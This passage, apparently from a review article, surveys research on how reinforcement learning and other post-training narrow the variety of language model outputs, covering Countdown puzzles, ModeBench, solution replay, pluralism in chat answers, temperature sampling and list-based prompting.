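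SFT on four solutions per puzzle gave a coverage of 0.709 at an accuracy of 33.3%. Zhou and Li conclude that learning to solve the puzzles doesn't inevitably cause narrowing. That seems right, but the comparison favours SFT, because the solver supplied a varied set of solutions, whereas the RL models had to find their own. The final GRPO model was also more accurate than any of the SFT models.

The length limit in the PPO test also complicates the result. Responses could run to 1,024 tokens during training but only 256 in the test. At step 275, 29% of responses contained a readable answer, and nearly all of those answers were correct. On the 33 lost puzzles, no response contained a readable answer. The model may still have been searching when it reached the limit, so some solutions may have been slow to reach rather than lost. This can't explain the fall in the GRPO run, where the limit was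 1,024 tokens and 94% of the final model's responses had a valid format.

### Starting a solution and finishing it

A model can miss a solution because it never starts it or because it starts and then makes a mistake. Zhou and Li separate the two by grouping solutions by their opening, meaning the first number and operator. In the example, 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 5 − 7 share the opening "4 ×". For any opening *b*:

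$$P(\text{solve via } b)=P(\text{start with } b)\times P(\text{finish}\mid \text{start with } b)$$

To estimate the second factor, the researchers ended the prompt with an opening they wrote themselves, such as "Let me try: 4 *", and let the model continue. They also tried prompts with no opening and prompts with a complete first calculation, such as 4 × 7 = 28. The table shows how often the model reached a valid solution with the chosen opening.

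| Text supplied | PPO, step 50 | PPO, step 275 | GRPO, step 25 | GRPO, step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No opening | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.056 | 0.104 |
| First number and operator | 0.113 | 0.212 | 0.131 | 0.188 |
| Complete first calculation | 0.102 | 0.276 | 0.143 | 0.225 |

In the final PPO model, supplying the opening raised the rate from 1.8% to 21.2%. Random arithmetic after the same opening would reach the target about 7% of the time, so the model wasn't just guessing. During training, it had also become better at finishing these solutions, even as the range of openings it chose on its own narrowed.

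The twelvefold increase exaggerates the effect, though. The test's prompt seems to have hurt the PPO model's performance, since it solved only 6% of puzzles with no opening supplied, compared with its usual 28.5%. The GRPO model gives a fairer comparison because it solved 43% with no opening, about as many as usual. Its rate less than doubled, from 0.104 to 0.188. Its success by any route fell from 43% to 35%, so it was worse at continuing from openings chosen for it than from its own.

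Some openings that the model had stopped using still worked well. The researchers found 28 that the PPO model had used in at least 5% of its step-50 samples but in none of 320 samples at step 275. When they supplied these openings, the final model completed 53% of its attempts, compared with 48% at step 50. It completed only 9% of its attempts from a wider set of 276 openings that it never used. Many of those had probably never been common, so RL may not be the reason the model handled them badly.

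They also compared how likely two PPO checkpoints, from steps 25 and 275, were to write out the solver's solutions. Log-probability per token fell 16 times as much before the first operator as after it. The part after the operator is longer, which makes the totals closer, but most of the total drop still came before the operator. The opening became about 5,000 times less likely and the rest about 20 times less likely.

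If a model mainly loses its openings, restoring some of its earlier parameters might bring them back. Zhou and Li replaced the parameters in nine of the final PPO model's later layers with the average of their values at steps 50 and 275. With 64 samples on each of 100 puzzles, coverage rose from 0.111 to 0.152. Accuracy was 30.5% instead of 27.8%, a difference that could be chance. Asking for a different method in the prompt raised coverage by only 0.014. Dang and colleagues found a similar result when they averaged whole checkpoints. Zhou and Li's result fits the idea that the openings were recoverable but doesn't prove it, because changing nine layers could have affected much more than the opening.

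### The same pattern in ordinary maths

Zhou and Li recorded the first calculation in each response to school maths problems, because nobody can list every way to solve one. They compared the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base models with the SimpleRL versions, which other researchers had trained with RL alone. Averaged over six maths benchmarks, the entropy of the first calculation fell by 30% in the smaller model and 41% in the larger one. The share of problems solved within 64 attempts hardly changed.

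In one problem, Henry plans to bake twice as many cookies as last year, but he bakes 15 too many, drops 5 and has 110 left. The task is to find how many he baked last year. A solver can work backwards (110 + 5 = 115, 115 − 15 = 100, 100 ÷ 2 = 50) or use the equation 2*x* + 15 − 5 = 110. The 7-billion-parameter base model got 59 of 64 attempts right and worked backwards in 10 of them. SimpleRL never worked backwards in 64 attempts and used the equation in 53. Most teachers would call these two different methods, so here a model lost an idea, or at least stopped using it, on a problem it could solve easily.

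The Olmo 3 models, which were trained with SFT and DPO before RL, didn't show the same pattern. Their first-calculation entropy was 1.19 after SFT, 1.27 after DPO and 1.14 after RL, while accuracy rose from 45% to 61%. The final model still worked backwards on the cookie problem in 6 of 64 attempts. Karouzos and colleagues also found that RL had little effect on the variety of Olmo 3's responses. But SimpleRL and Olmo 3 differ in much more than their order of training, so the comparison can't show that earlier SFT or DPO protected Olmo 3's variety.

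### Five kinds of puzzle

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, tested whether the narrowing extends beyond Countdown. Their benchmark, ModeBench, has five kinds of problem, each with a program that checks an answer and identifies which solution it represents. The last column gives the average number of known solutions per problem at the easiest of five levels of difficulty.

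| Problem | Task | Two correct answers differ if they have different | Known solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Finish colouring a network so that no two linked points match | Colours at the points | 6.3 |
| Countdown | Reach a target number | Calculations | 4.5 |
| Python | Write a one-line function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers | Divisors | 229 |
| MathIR | Choose steps from a menu to solve an equation | Intermediate equations | 5 |
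| PantryPlan | Choose ingredients for a snack that meets nutritional limits | Sets of ingredients | 18.2 |

A plain count of different correct answers can mislead when accuracy changes. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time and divides its correct answers evenly between two solutions. Eight samples will contain 0.67 different correct solutions on average. If RL makes the model right every time but always in the same way, the count rises to 1, even though the model has lost one of its two solutions. ModeBench therefore uses pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD), the chance that two randomly drawn correct answers differ. In the example, PCMD falls from 0.5 to 0.

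The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each kind of problem with three RL algorithms: GRPO, Dr. GRPO (a variant that scales rewards differently) and MaxRL (which gives correct answers more weight when they are rare). They repeated each run with five random seeds and tested the models on 128 new problems of the same kind. Diversity was lower after RL in 14 of the 15 combinations of problem type and algorithm. The starting model solved 73 of the 128 Python problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, that number was as low as 22.

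This is the most direct evidence so far that RLVR reduces the number of solutions a model uses, because each comparison starts with the model before any RL and the measure excludes wrong answers. Under GRPO and Dr. GRPO, average diversity fell by about 99% in a model with half a billion parameters and by 51 to 65% in two larger models.

In some of the smallest model's runs, RL also failed to teach the task properly. After Dr. GRPO training on the Python problems, the model gave the same answer word for word all eight times it was given a problem, and it solved only about a third of them. GRPO and Dr. GRPO get no training signal from a group of answers that all earn the same reward, and only 1.5% of the groups in these runs contained both right and wrong answers. The 99% figure therefore includes models that repeat themselves because training stalled, as well as models that found a reliable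 method and stick to it.

### What the strongest models do

d'Aliberti and colleagues also gave the problems to seven commercial or frontier models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026. They asked it to solve each of 128 harder graph-colouring problems eight times. All 1,024 answers were correct, but each problem received only 1.16 different colourings on average. Two correct answers to the same problem matched 95% of the time, whereas they would have matched about 19% of the time if the model had chosen evenly among the possible colourings.

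Taking more samples increased the number of solutions only a little. With 512 answers to each of 32 problems, GPT-5.6 Sol found between 1.7 and 2.6 colourings on average, depending on difficulty. On the harder Python problems, it found 1.3 solutions out of about 355. Across all seven models, the average effective number of solutions (the Simpson version) ranged from 1.17 for Claude Opus 5 to 1.47 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Some much smaller and less accurate models produced more varied solutions.

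None of these results includes a comparison from before RL, so they don't show that RL caused the repetition. A model that reasons before answering might instead repeat itself because it tries the colours in numerical order and stops at the first arrangement that works. Turning off reasoning increased diversity a good deal in Grok 4.3 and Kimi K3, which fits that explanation, but reduced it in GPT-5.6 Sol. The wording of the prompt also affected diversity. Removing guidance about the order of steps from the original MathIR prompt added almost one distinct solution, on average, to each set of eight correct answers from GPT-5.6 Sol.

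Different models also tend to find different solutions. For all 21 pairs of models, four answers from each model contained more distinct solutions than eight answers from a single model did on average. The increase was small, between 0.1 and 0.3 of a solution.

### Practising solutions already found

To break the winner-takes-all cycle, in which rare correct solutions get little reinforcement, d'Aliberti and colleagues store solutions. The first time a model finds a new correct solution to a training problem, their method saves one example of it, up to 16 per problem. It keeps returning to the saved examples and trains the model to make all of them more likely, with equal weight, however often the model found each one. The extra loss for a problem *x* with a set *B* of saved examples is:

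$$L_{\text{replay}}=-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{e\in B}\frac{\log \pi(e\mid x)}{|e|}$$

Dividing by the length of the example, |*e*|, stops long solutions from counting for more than short ones.

In a simplified model with a separate logit for each solution, a saved solution with probability *p* gets an extra push of λ(1/*k* − *p*), where *k* is the number of saved solutions and λ is the weight of the extra loss. If there are two saved solutions and one has fallen to a probability of 0.001, it gets an extra push of 0.499λ, while ordinary RL would give it a push of at most 0.001. The researchers prove that no saved solution's probability can fall to zero in this model, but they don't prove that it stays high enough for the solution to appear in practice.

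The table shows how much replay added to pass@8 and to diversity (PCMD) under two RL algorithms, averaged over the five kinds of problem.

| Model | Dr. GRPO: pass@8 | Dr. GRPO: diversity | MaxRL: pass@8 | MaxRL: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.34 | +0.29 | +0.31 | +0.30 |
| Falcon3-1B | +0.44 | +0.27 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.28 | +0.13 | +0.15 | +0.09 |

The gains in pass@8 are surprisingly large for a method meant to preserve variety. Some of them must come from runs that would have stalled without replay, since the model can still learn from saved examples when all its new answers earn the same reward. But replay also helped where ordinary training was clearly working. In the six Dr. GRPO comparisons that met the researchers' strictest test for this, replay added 0.25 to pass@8 and 0.14 to diversity.

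Saving only the first correct solution to each problem gave more than half the diversity gain of full replay. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, average diversity was 0.004 after ordinary Dr. GRPO, 0.218 when the method saved only the first correct solution, and 0.372 with full replay. Perhaps the first solution a model finds often differs from the one it later produces most often, so replaying the first keeps both in use.

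A strong KL penalty worked better than replay on some problems and much worse on others. On PantryPlan, where the starting model's solutions were already varied, the penalty gave a diversity of 0.93 and a pass@8 of 0.83, compared with 0.56 and 0.80 for replay with Dr. GRPO. On MathIR, pass@8 was 0.21 with the penalty and 0.82 with replay. The penalty can preserve only the variety that the model starts with, whereas replay is limited to solutions the model finds during training.

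The researchers also tested whether the extra solutions were useful. They collected four correct answers to a problem, then withdrew an option, such as a colour or an ingredient, that some of the problem's solutions needed. With Dr. GRPO, replay raised the chance of at least one answer still working by about 20 percentage points on graph colouring and 10 on PantryPlan. Replay made almost no difference on MathIR, where even the replay-trained models nearly always used one solution.

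### Convergence in written reasoning

ModeBench's training prompts ask for an answer without explanation, but most RLVR trains models that write out their reasoning. In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026) looked for distinct lines of reasoning in maths and programming responses. They sampled 256 responses to each problem and grouped those whose text overlapped heavily. The table shows the average number of groups among correct responses. The models in the maths rows have 1.5 billion parameters, and those in the programming row have 7 billion.

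| Test | Base model | Base + RL | Base + SFT | Base + SFT + RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 4.4 | 3.3 | 22.2 | 22.5 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 4.4 | 2.3 | 14.4 | 7.0 |
| AMC 2023 (maths) | 15.1 | 8.0 | 26.4 | 16.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 23.6 | 5.8 | 48.9 | 26.6 |

RL reduced the number of groups in seven of the eight comparisons and barely changed it in the other, AIME 2024 after SFT. RL usually makes more of a model's responses correct, which should increase the number of groups among them, so higher accuracy probably doesn't explain the fall. The rise after SFT is weaker evidence of a change in variety, because SFT on a stronger model's solutions also produces more correct responses. Grouping responses by shared strings of characters can also put two wordings of one method in different groups, so the number of groups isn't the number of ideas.

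To look at individual steps, Matsutani and colleagues converted every sentence into an embedding and sorted the sentences into 2,000 clusters. They then treated each response as a path through a graph whose points were the clusters. When they ranked the points by how often the paths visited them, the frequency fell roughly exponentially with rank *r*, in proportion to e^(−λ*r*). RL multiplied λ by about 2.5 on average, and SFT reduced it to about a third.

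For a long exponential list, the effective number of points, or kinds of step, is approximately 2/λ (the Simpson version). A decline 2.5 times as steep means about 60% fewer kinds of step in regular use, and a decline one-third as steep means about three times as many. But a graph of this kind combines variety within a response with variety between responses, so a model could use many kinds of step in every response and still solve the problem the same way each time. The SFT models may have had more variety within each response because they had learned to imitate reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, which tends to be long and to include checks and fresh starts.

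Convergence also seems to be stronger on problems a model was trained on during RL. In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and with DAPO and sampled 32 responses to each of 300 training problems at successive checkpoints. Variety of wording, logical disagreement and embedding distance all fell steadily over training. They then looked for three-word or three-symbol sequences that recurred in at least half the responses to a problem, and grouped the ones that carried the reasoning. Most problems had between two and four groups, so the model seemed to keep a few fixed lines of reasoning for each problem rather than one.

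About 45% of training problems had at most two such groups, compared with 22% of problems the model hadn't seen. Recurring sequences also became more common on unseen problems, but more slowly. Narrowing therefore also occurs on unseen problems, but it is weaker than on training problems.

Zhang and colleagues used this difference to detect which problems a model had trained on. Their method samples several responses to a problem, counts the edits needed to turn each one into the most similar other response, and averages the smallest of these counts. A low average suggests that the model trained on the problem. Given one problem from training and one new one, the method tells them apart correctly about 70% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. For some models, the new problems came from different and often harder collections, which could itself have made the responses more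 varied. In the four models with planted training problems, the rate ranged from 57% to 80%, so the method does better than guessing but is unreliable for any single problem.

### Are puzzle solutions ideas?

A new solution to a puzzle isn't always a new idea. One ModeBench problem is to write a function that, given 18, 82, 91 or 93, returns a divisor other than 1 and the number itself. There are 32 possible combinations of answers. Returning the smallest divisor each time gives 2, 2, 7 and 3, while returning the largest gives 9, 41, 13 and 31. A programmer could reasonably call those two different ideas, but most of the other 30 combinations are arbitrary mixtures. Similarly, few people would call swapping red and blue throughout a colouring a new idea.

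d'Aliberti and colleagues repeated some of their analysis with broader definitions, for example treating colourings as the same if they differed only in which colour was which. Most of the benefits of replay survived, but the one for Python largely disappeared. With the original prompts, replay had added about 0.4 of a solution per eight samples on the harder problems. When divisors that multiply to give the original number counted as the same, it added 0.08 at one level and nothing at the next. The fall from 73 Python problems to 22 should carry less weight for the same reason, since a model may have lost many combinations of divisors but few ways of thinking about the task.

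Other examples are closer to what people usually mean by an idea. Working backwards and writing an equation are different approaches to the cookie problem, and a snack of almonds and bananas is a different suggestion from one of carrots and sunflower seeds. But in the PantryPlan task, the model writes only six binary digits, one for each ingredient, and never has to generate an ingredient that isn't on the list.

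The training was also much narrower than a chatbot's. Each ModeBench model trained on one kind of puzzle, going through the same 384 problems eight times, and every correct answer earned the same reward. The results are strong evidence that RLVR can make a model stop producing good solutions on the kind of task it trains on, but weak evidence about café names or short stories, for which developers usually use graded rewards. With graded rewards, GX-Chen and colleagues saw almost no change in the number of distinct answers to creative requests.

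## Is the narrowing only the loss of bad answers?

One defence of post-training is that most of the variety it removes was worthless. A base model asked for a short story may drift into a page of book reviews, or repeat one sentence until it reaches the length limit. Because these failures differ from one another, they raise the model's diversity score, and a model that stops producing them appears to have fewer ideas.

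Suppose a base model and a tuned model each give 16 answers to the same request. The base model gives eight unusable answers, all different, and eight usable ones that contain five ideas in total. The tuned model's answers are all usable and contain six ideas, but eleven of them share one idea and the other five ideas appear once each.

| What is counted | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
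| Different answers of any kind | 13 | 6 |
| Ideas among the usable answers | 5 | 6 |
| Ideas in eight usable answers | 5 | 3.5 on average |

The 3.5 comes from picking eight of the tuned model's answers at random, which always include the common idea and have an even chance of including each of the other five. All three rows are correct. Training more than halved the raw count, but someone who sends 16 requests now gets one more good idea than before. The good answers have also become more repetitive, and the objection doesn't account for that.

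### More working programs, more repetition among them

Shypula and colleagues designed a score for programs, effective semantic diversity, to address this objection. It is the number of different behaviours among the working programs divided by the number of programs sampled. The same calculation gives the base model in the example 5/16, or 0.31, and the tuned model 6/16, or 0.38.

In their main test, each model wrote 32 programs for each of the 108 open-ended programming problems. The researchers compared 19 models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, many of them from successive stages of the Tülu recipes, and used three styles of prompt. The table gives effect sizes (Cohen's *d*), each of which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. An effect size above 0.8 is usually considered large, and a positive number means the second kind of model scored higher.

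| Comparison | Share of programs that work | Effective semantic diversity | Embedding distance | Variety among working programs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, then RL | +1.67 | +1.54 | −2.12 | not reported |
| SFT, then DPO | +0.51 | +0.39 | −1.52 | −0.71 |
| SFT, then RL | +3.19 | +2.49 | −2.29 | −3.12 |
| DPO, then RL | +0.10 | −0.14 | −0.01 | −0.43 |

The comparison of SFT with RL shows the same reversal as the invented example. The RL-trained models look much less varied by embedding distance, but they produce more distinct behaviours in the same number of attempts (32) when only working programs count, because many more of their programs work. The test used nine pairs of models and prompts. Its *p*-value of 0.004 is the lowest possible with nine pairs, so the RL-trained model must have been ahead in all nine.

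The gain shouldn't be credited to RL, though, because the RL-trained models in those nine pairs had been through DPO first, so the comparison covers both stages. The last row isolates the RL stage, and every difference in it could be chance. In a repeat of the experiment with a stricter format (the program had to return a list of fewer than 1,000 whole numbers), the RL-trained models had slightly lower effective diversity than the DPO models (effect size −0.44, *p* = 0.039).

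The last column is equivalent to picking eight usable answers from each model. Here the RL-trained models do much worse than the SFT models, again in all nine pairs. Shypula and colleagues report this and conclude that the larger number of good programs more than makes up for the repetition. They also say preference tuning reduces variety of form while preserving variety of content. That fits the full sets of 32 programs, but among the working programs alone, only variety of content clearly fell.

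The quality test also sets a very low standard. It accepts a function that ignores its input and returns zero, but rejects a clever function that fails on one odd test case. For a base model, the test largely measures whether the model gives a function in the required form. That matters to anyone who wants to run the program, but a model that can't follow the format may still produce many ideas for functions.

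### The same trade in writing

Shypula and colleagues tried the idea on prose too, with ten prompts each for stories, argumentative essays and brainstorming. No program can check a story, so they had GPT-4.1 mini rate the quality *q* of each response and the difference *d* between pairs of responses. One of their two combined scores multiplies the ratings:

$$\text{score}(i,j)=d_{ij}\times q_i\times q_j$$

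The following figures for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and the Tülu 3 models built on it are out of 100 and average the reported results over the three prompt styles.

| Model | Quality | Diversity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 33 | 72 | 9.3 |
| After SFT | 57 | 59 | 19.4 |
| After DPO | 88 | 32 | 19.2 |
| After RL | 89 | 28 | 18.8 |

SFT clearly helped, since quality rose a lot and diversity fell only a little. Between SFT and the end of RL, diversity fell by half and the combined score stayed flat. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the combined score fell from 19.4 to 18.1. The researchers write that RL-trained models generally outperform SFT models in writing, as they do in code. These averages don't show that advantage, and the advantage in their separate comparison on creative writing could be due to chance.

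The combined score can stay flat even when diversity falls by more than half, because quality enters the formula twice and raising it from 57 to 89 multiplies the score by about 2.4. That exchange suits someone who wants one polished story, but a novelist who is looking for plots and will rewrite every sentence anyway loses about half the variety they wanted. The judge's quality rating also covered spelling, paragraphing and vocabulary, so a base model's story can rate poorly even if its plot is good.

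### One long answer in place of five short ones

The loss may also be only apparent, because one response can combine several good ideas. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that most of the apparent drop in diversity occurs because post-training removes irrelevant and unhelpful text and produces longer answers that each cover what a base model would spread over several.

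Suppose someone asks a base model and a tuned model five times each how to manage their time better. The base model suggests keeping a diary, then switching off the phone, then doing the hardest job first, then the diary again, then saying no to meetings. The tuned model lists all four suggestions every time. The base model has given four distinct responses and the tuned model only one, but both have made the same four suggestions, and the tuned model's user needed to ask only once. Lake and colleagues call variety across samples "distributional pluralism", and they use "Overton pluralism" for a single response that covers the range of reasonable answers. They took both terms from earlier work on how models can represent differing values.

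They tested this with Llama 2 7B and its chat version on 434 short questions about disputed topics (for example, whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark) and 50 open-ended requests for information or advice. For each prompt, they drew five responses and measured the vocabulary overlap between each pair, which is the number of word stems found in both responses divided by the number found in either. The average overlap rose from 0.17 in the base model to 0.36 in the chat model on the disputed questions, and from 0.11 to 0.34 on the open-ended requests. The chat model's responses were also longer than the base model's, about eleven times as long on the disputed questions and nearly four times as long on the open-ended requests.

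Next they checked whether the chat model's responses had lost useful content. For each question, GPT-4 rated from 1 to 5 how fully the chat model's response covered the content of base-model responses, and separately rated how helpful the base responses were. On the open-ended requests, base responses with a lot of uncovered content tended to be unhelpful, and helpful ones tended to be covered. On the disputed questions, GPT-4 also sorted responses by the side they took. The base model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat model presented both sides much more often and more consistently. If three of five answers say yes and two say no, the effective number of positions (the Shannon version) is 1.96. If all five present both sides, the effective number is only 1, although a reader learns more from any one of them.

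This explanation is convincing for advice and controversial questions, and it exposes a flaw in any measure that treats a response as one idea. Schaeffer and colleagues had the same problem when a few models offered several metaphors for time in one answer. But Lake's own results suggest that it can't be the whole explanation. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest overlap of any model on the disputed questions, 0.45, yet its responses were only a quarter as long as the Llama chat model's. Shorter responses have less room for several answers.

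In another comparison directly relevant to the quality objection, they gave the base model no further training but began its prompt with three example questions and well-written answers.

| Model | Helpfulness, disputed questions | Overlap, disputed questions | Helpfulness, open-ended requests | Overlap, open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.21 | 0.17 | 3.08 | 0.11 |
| Base with examples | 4.00 | 0.23 | 4.34 | 0.24 |
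| Chat | 4.78 | 0.36 | 4.94 | 0.34 |

The examples produced about 70% of the gain in helpfulness on both sets of questions, but only about a third of the rise in overlap on the disputed questions and a little over half on the open-ended ones. If overlap rose only because the answers improved, it should have risen in proportion to helpfulness. The chat model's answers were about twice as long, which probably accounts for some of the remaining gap in overlap, since longer texts on one subject tend to share more words.

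The search for missing content was also fairly weak, because five samples won't include many rare ideas. GPT-4 rated whole responses, so a rambling answer with one original suggestion would score low on helpfulness, and its disappearance wouldn't count as a loss. The comparison is also weak evidence about RL, because the chat model had been through both SFT and RLHF and the researchers didn't test the model in between. And while a long answer can include several pieces of advice, a model can't combine five short stories into one in the same way. When GPT-4o recommended the same car five times in a row, its answers didn't include other cars.

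### Which requests call for variety?

Whether a lost answer was a bad one depends on the request. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts requests into eight kinds and defines a useful difference between two responses for each kind.

| Kind of request | Example | Differences that matter |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | None |
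| Many correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | Another correct answer |
| Random choice | Roll an imaginary six-sided die | Another option |
| Problem with a checkable solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | Another way of solving it |
| Practical or design problem | Design a comfortable room that uses little energy | Another way of solving it |
| Encyclopedia question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | Another factual perspective |
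| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Other creative elements, such as plot or genre |
| Advice or opinion | A good Mother's Day gift | Another view |

On the first kind of task, a model that narrows to one correct answer has improved. On the fourth, it should narrow to one final answer but keep several ways of reaching it. A single embedding distance doesn't distinguish these cases, and an average over many tasks combines welcome losses of diversity with unwelcome ones. The Olmo 3 averages have this problem because their 15 tasks include school maths, stories and contested values.

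To check that their categories match what people notice, Jain and colleagues showed 105 pairs of GPT-4o responses to 22 people. Half the people judged whether a user would find the two responses meaningfully different, and the other half applied the definition for that kind of request. The majority verdicts of the two groups correlated at 0.90. Several automatic measures were also compared with the verdicts of the group that hadn't seen the definitions. Judgments by language models given the definitions correlated with those verdicts at 0.90 to 0.94, embedding distance at 0.78, vocabulary at 0.63 and the *NoveltyBench* classifier at 0.60.

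The judge models' advantage over embedding distance is smallest on creative writing, where it would be most useful. Two of the three models agreed with people less well than embedding distance did (0.74 and 0.67 against 0.79), and only Claude Sonnet 4 did better, at 0.87. People also agreed with one another least on the creative writing pairs. Each kind of request had only 15 pairs, so these gaps could easily change in a larger study. The researchers left out maths problems because their raters didn't know enough maths to judge them, so the study doesn't show whether people see two routes to the same answer as meaningfully different.

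### Good answers that stopped appearing

The narrowing also removes good answers. The simplest example is choosing a random number from 0 to 10, where every number is as good as any other. West and Potts counted only valid answers, and post-trained models still kept choosing the same few numbers. The pattern holds in harder tasks where a program removes the incorrect answers before variety is measured. Olmo 3 lost variety among its correct answers on most of the tasks that allowed this check, and the ModeBench models nearly always lost some during RL.

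The objection is much stronger for base models and for tasks on which they mostly fail. On HumanEval, less than a tenth of Olmo 3's lost variety came from correct programs becoming more alike. The objection is also hard to rebut for stories, because there is no agreed standard for a usable story. A judge model nearly always picked the post-trained Olmo 3's stories over the base model's, so a standard set at the post-trained model's level would exclude nearly all the base model's stories, including those with original plots. A lower standard would admit many more of those plots, along with a good deal of poor prose.

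The number of samples matters as well. If a share *q* of a model's answers are usable, an idea that makes up a share *u* of the usable ones appears in each sample with probability *q* × *u*. As long as each idea is rare, raising *q* therefore has nearly the same effect as taking more samples, but it can't add an idea the model has lost. For example, a base model might give usable answers only a quarter of the time but spread them evenly over 20 ideas, while a tuned model's answers are all usable but contain only six ideas.

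| Samples | Usable ideas, base model | Usable ideas, tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| 32 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 14.3 | 6.0 |

The tuned model starts far ahead, but the base model overtakes it at about 29 samples. Shypula and colleagues took 32 samples per problem, so their finding applies to searches of roughly that size, and a larger search might rank the same models differently. A larger search also requires a way to discard the failures. A computer can discard failed programs very easily, but a person would have to read about 75 useless café names to find the 14 good ideas in the bottom row.

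## Can the missing ideas be brought back?

Suppose a chatbot compares time to a river in three hundred separate conversations. If it compares time to a weaver or a thief under a different prompt or sampling setting, then training didn't erase those metaphors, and they were only unlikely under the original conditions. This test works only if the new prompt doesn't contain the idea itself, because almost any model will compare time to a weaver when told to. Recovering an idea also doesn't show that training made it rare, since it may have been just as rare in the base model. Failing to recover an idea is only weak evidence that it's gone, because another prompt might have worked.

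Developers can also get more ideas by using an earlier version of the model or changing how they train it. Either may be enough for a user, but it is weaker evidence that the narrowed model still had the ideas.

### Raising the temperature

The simplest remedy is a higher temperature, which shifts probability from likely tokens to unlikely ones, both good and bad. Suppose someone asks for a random city and every city is a single token. The model gives one city a probability of 0.90, nine others 0.01 each, and a thousand nonsensical tokens a combined 0.01.

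| Temperature | Favourite city | Nine other cities together | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 51% | 23% | 26% |
| 2 | 19% | 18% | 63% |

At a temperature of 1.5, the other nine cities appear more than twice as often as before, but a quarter of the answers are nonsense. At 2, the nine cities become less common again because nonsensical tokens far outnumber them.

Keeping only the ten most likely tokens would solve the problem here, since every city ranks above the nonsense. Real models rarely rank tokens so neatly, as Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues found in *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026). They studied 14 models, and they give the example of GPT-5.5, which kept answering "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. They took partly written answers to *NoveltyBench* prompts, forced the model to continue with each candidate token in turn, and let it finish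 each answer in the most likely way. A judge model then decided which answers were acceptable. Good and bad tokens were mixed together far down the ranking, so a strict cut-off lost many good continuations and a loose one let in bad ones. Larger models did only slightly better.

These losses multiply over a response. If a cut-off removes a fifth of the good continuations at each of ten branching points, only about 11% of the good answers can still be produced.

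Uneven probabilities limit how many valid answers temperature sampling can cover, even when every good token ranks above every bad one. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove this for a simplified case in which probability falls geometrically with rank. As the share of answers required to be valid approaches 100%, the effective share of the valid answers that temperature sampling can cover falls to at most about 1/2^*m*, where *m* is the number of points with more than one valid choice. With five such points, the limit is about 3%.

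Their clearest evidence that missing answers survive comes from asking Llama 3.1 8B to name a random US state. They gave the sampler the number of valid tokens at each step, but not the tokens themselves, and it kept that many from the top of the ranking. At the best temperature, every answer was a real state and the states were about equally common. The model had therefore ranked all the states above invalid answers. Ordinary sampling fell short because the states' probabilities were so uneven and no standard cut-off separated valid tokens from invalid ones. The method can't be used for open-ended requests, such as metaphors for time, because nobody knows how many good answers there are.

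For open-ended requests, the researchers similarly restricted the first two steps to tokens that the judge had approved, then let the model continue normally. Embedding diversity was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary cut-off and 0.25 with no cut-off. The scores varied a lot between cases, and embedding diversity isn't a count of ideas, but the result suggests that the model could still produce acceptable alternatives. Banayeeanzade and colleagues don't identify which stage of training makes these alternatives so unlikely.

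### Asking for several answers at once

In Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method from 2025, the user asks the model for a list of responses with their probabilities. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the user requests five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities. A list helps because each new joke can depend on the ones already written, as each number could when West and Potts asked for ten random numbers in one response. But the list may still be much the same in every conversation, in which case a thousand users would each get one of roughly the same five jokes.

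The method comes with an explanation for the narrowing, called typicality bias. People who rate responses tend to prefer familiar text to unusual text, so preference data favours typical answers even when others are just as good. RLHF could magnify a small bias of this kind. Suppose raters in effect add a bonus of *b* log π_ref(*y*) to the reward of each response, so that responses the starting model finds likely earn more. For two equally good answers, the optimum under a KL penalty of strength β then becomes:

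$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b')}=\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b')}\right)^{1+b/\beta}$$

If the answers start with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 and *b* equals β, their ratio grows from 3 to 9. If *b* is five times β, the ratio grows to 729, and with no bonus it would stay at 3. The bias would be in the data, so a better RL algorithm alone wouldn't remove it. Asking for a list would reduce repetition whatever its cause, so the success of a list prompt isn't evidence for the bias.

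The probabilities may not add much either. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares Verbalized Sampling with a plain request for all the answers, using simple questions that have many correct answers. The table shows the share of possible answers that each method's list covered.

| Prompt | Llama 8B, up to 20 answers | Llama 8B, up to 100 | GPT-4o, up to 20 | GPT-4o, up to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
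| Plain request for all answers | 66.7% | 92.4% | 67.2% | 92.8% |
| Original Verbalized Sampling prompt | 60.3% | 89.3% | 56.1% | 77.6% |

Coverage counts different answers, so rewording an answer doesn't raise it. It doesn't measure how good a joke or story is, however. The plain request scored highest in every column. Both prompts recovered most of the answers from post-trained models, which shows that post-training hadn't erased them. But listing known answers is easier than producing new metaphors.

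### Suggesting a different approach

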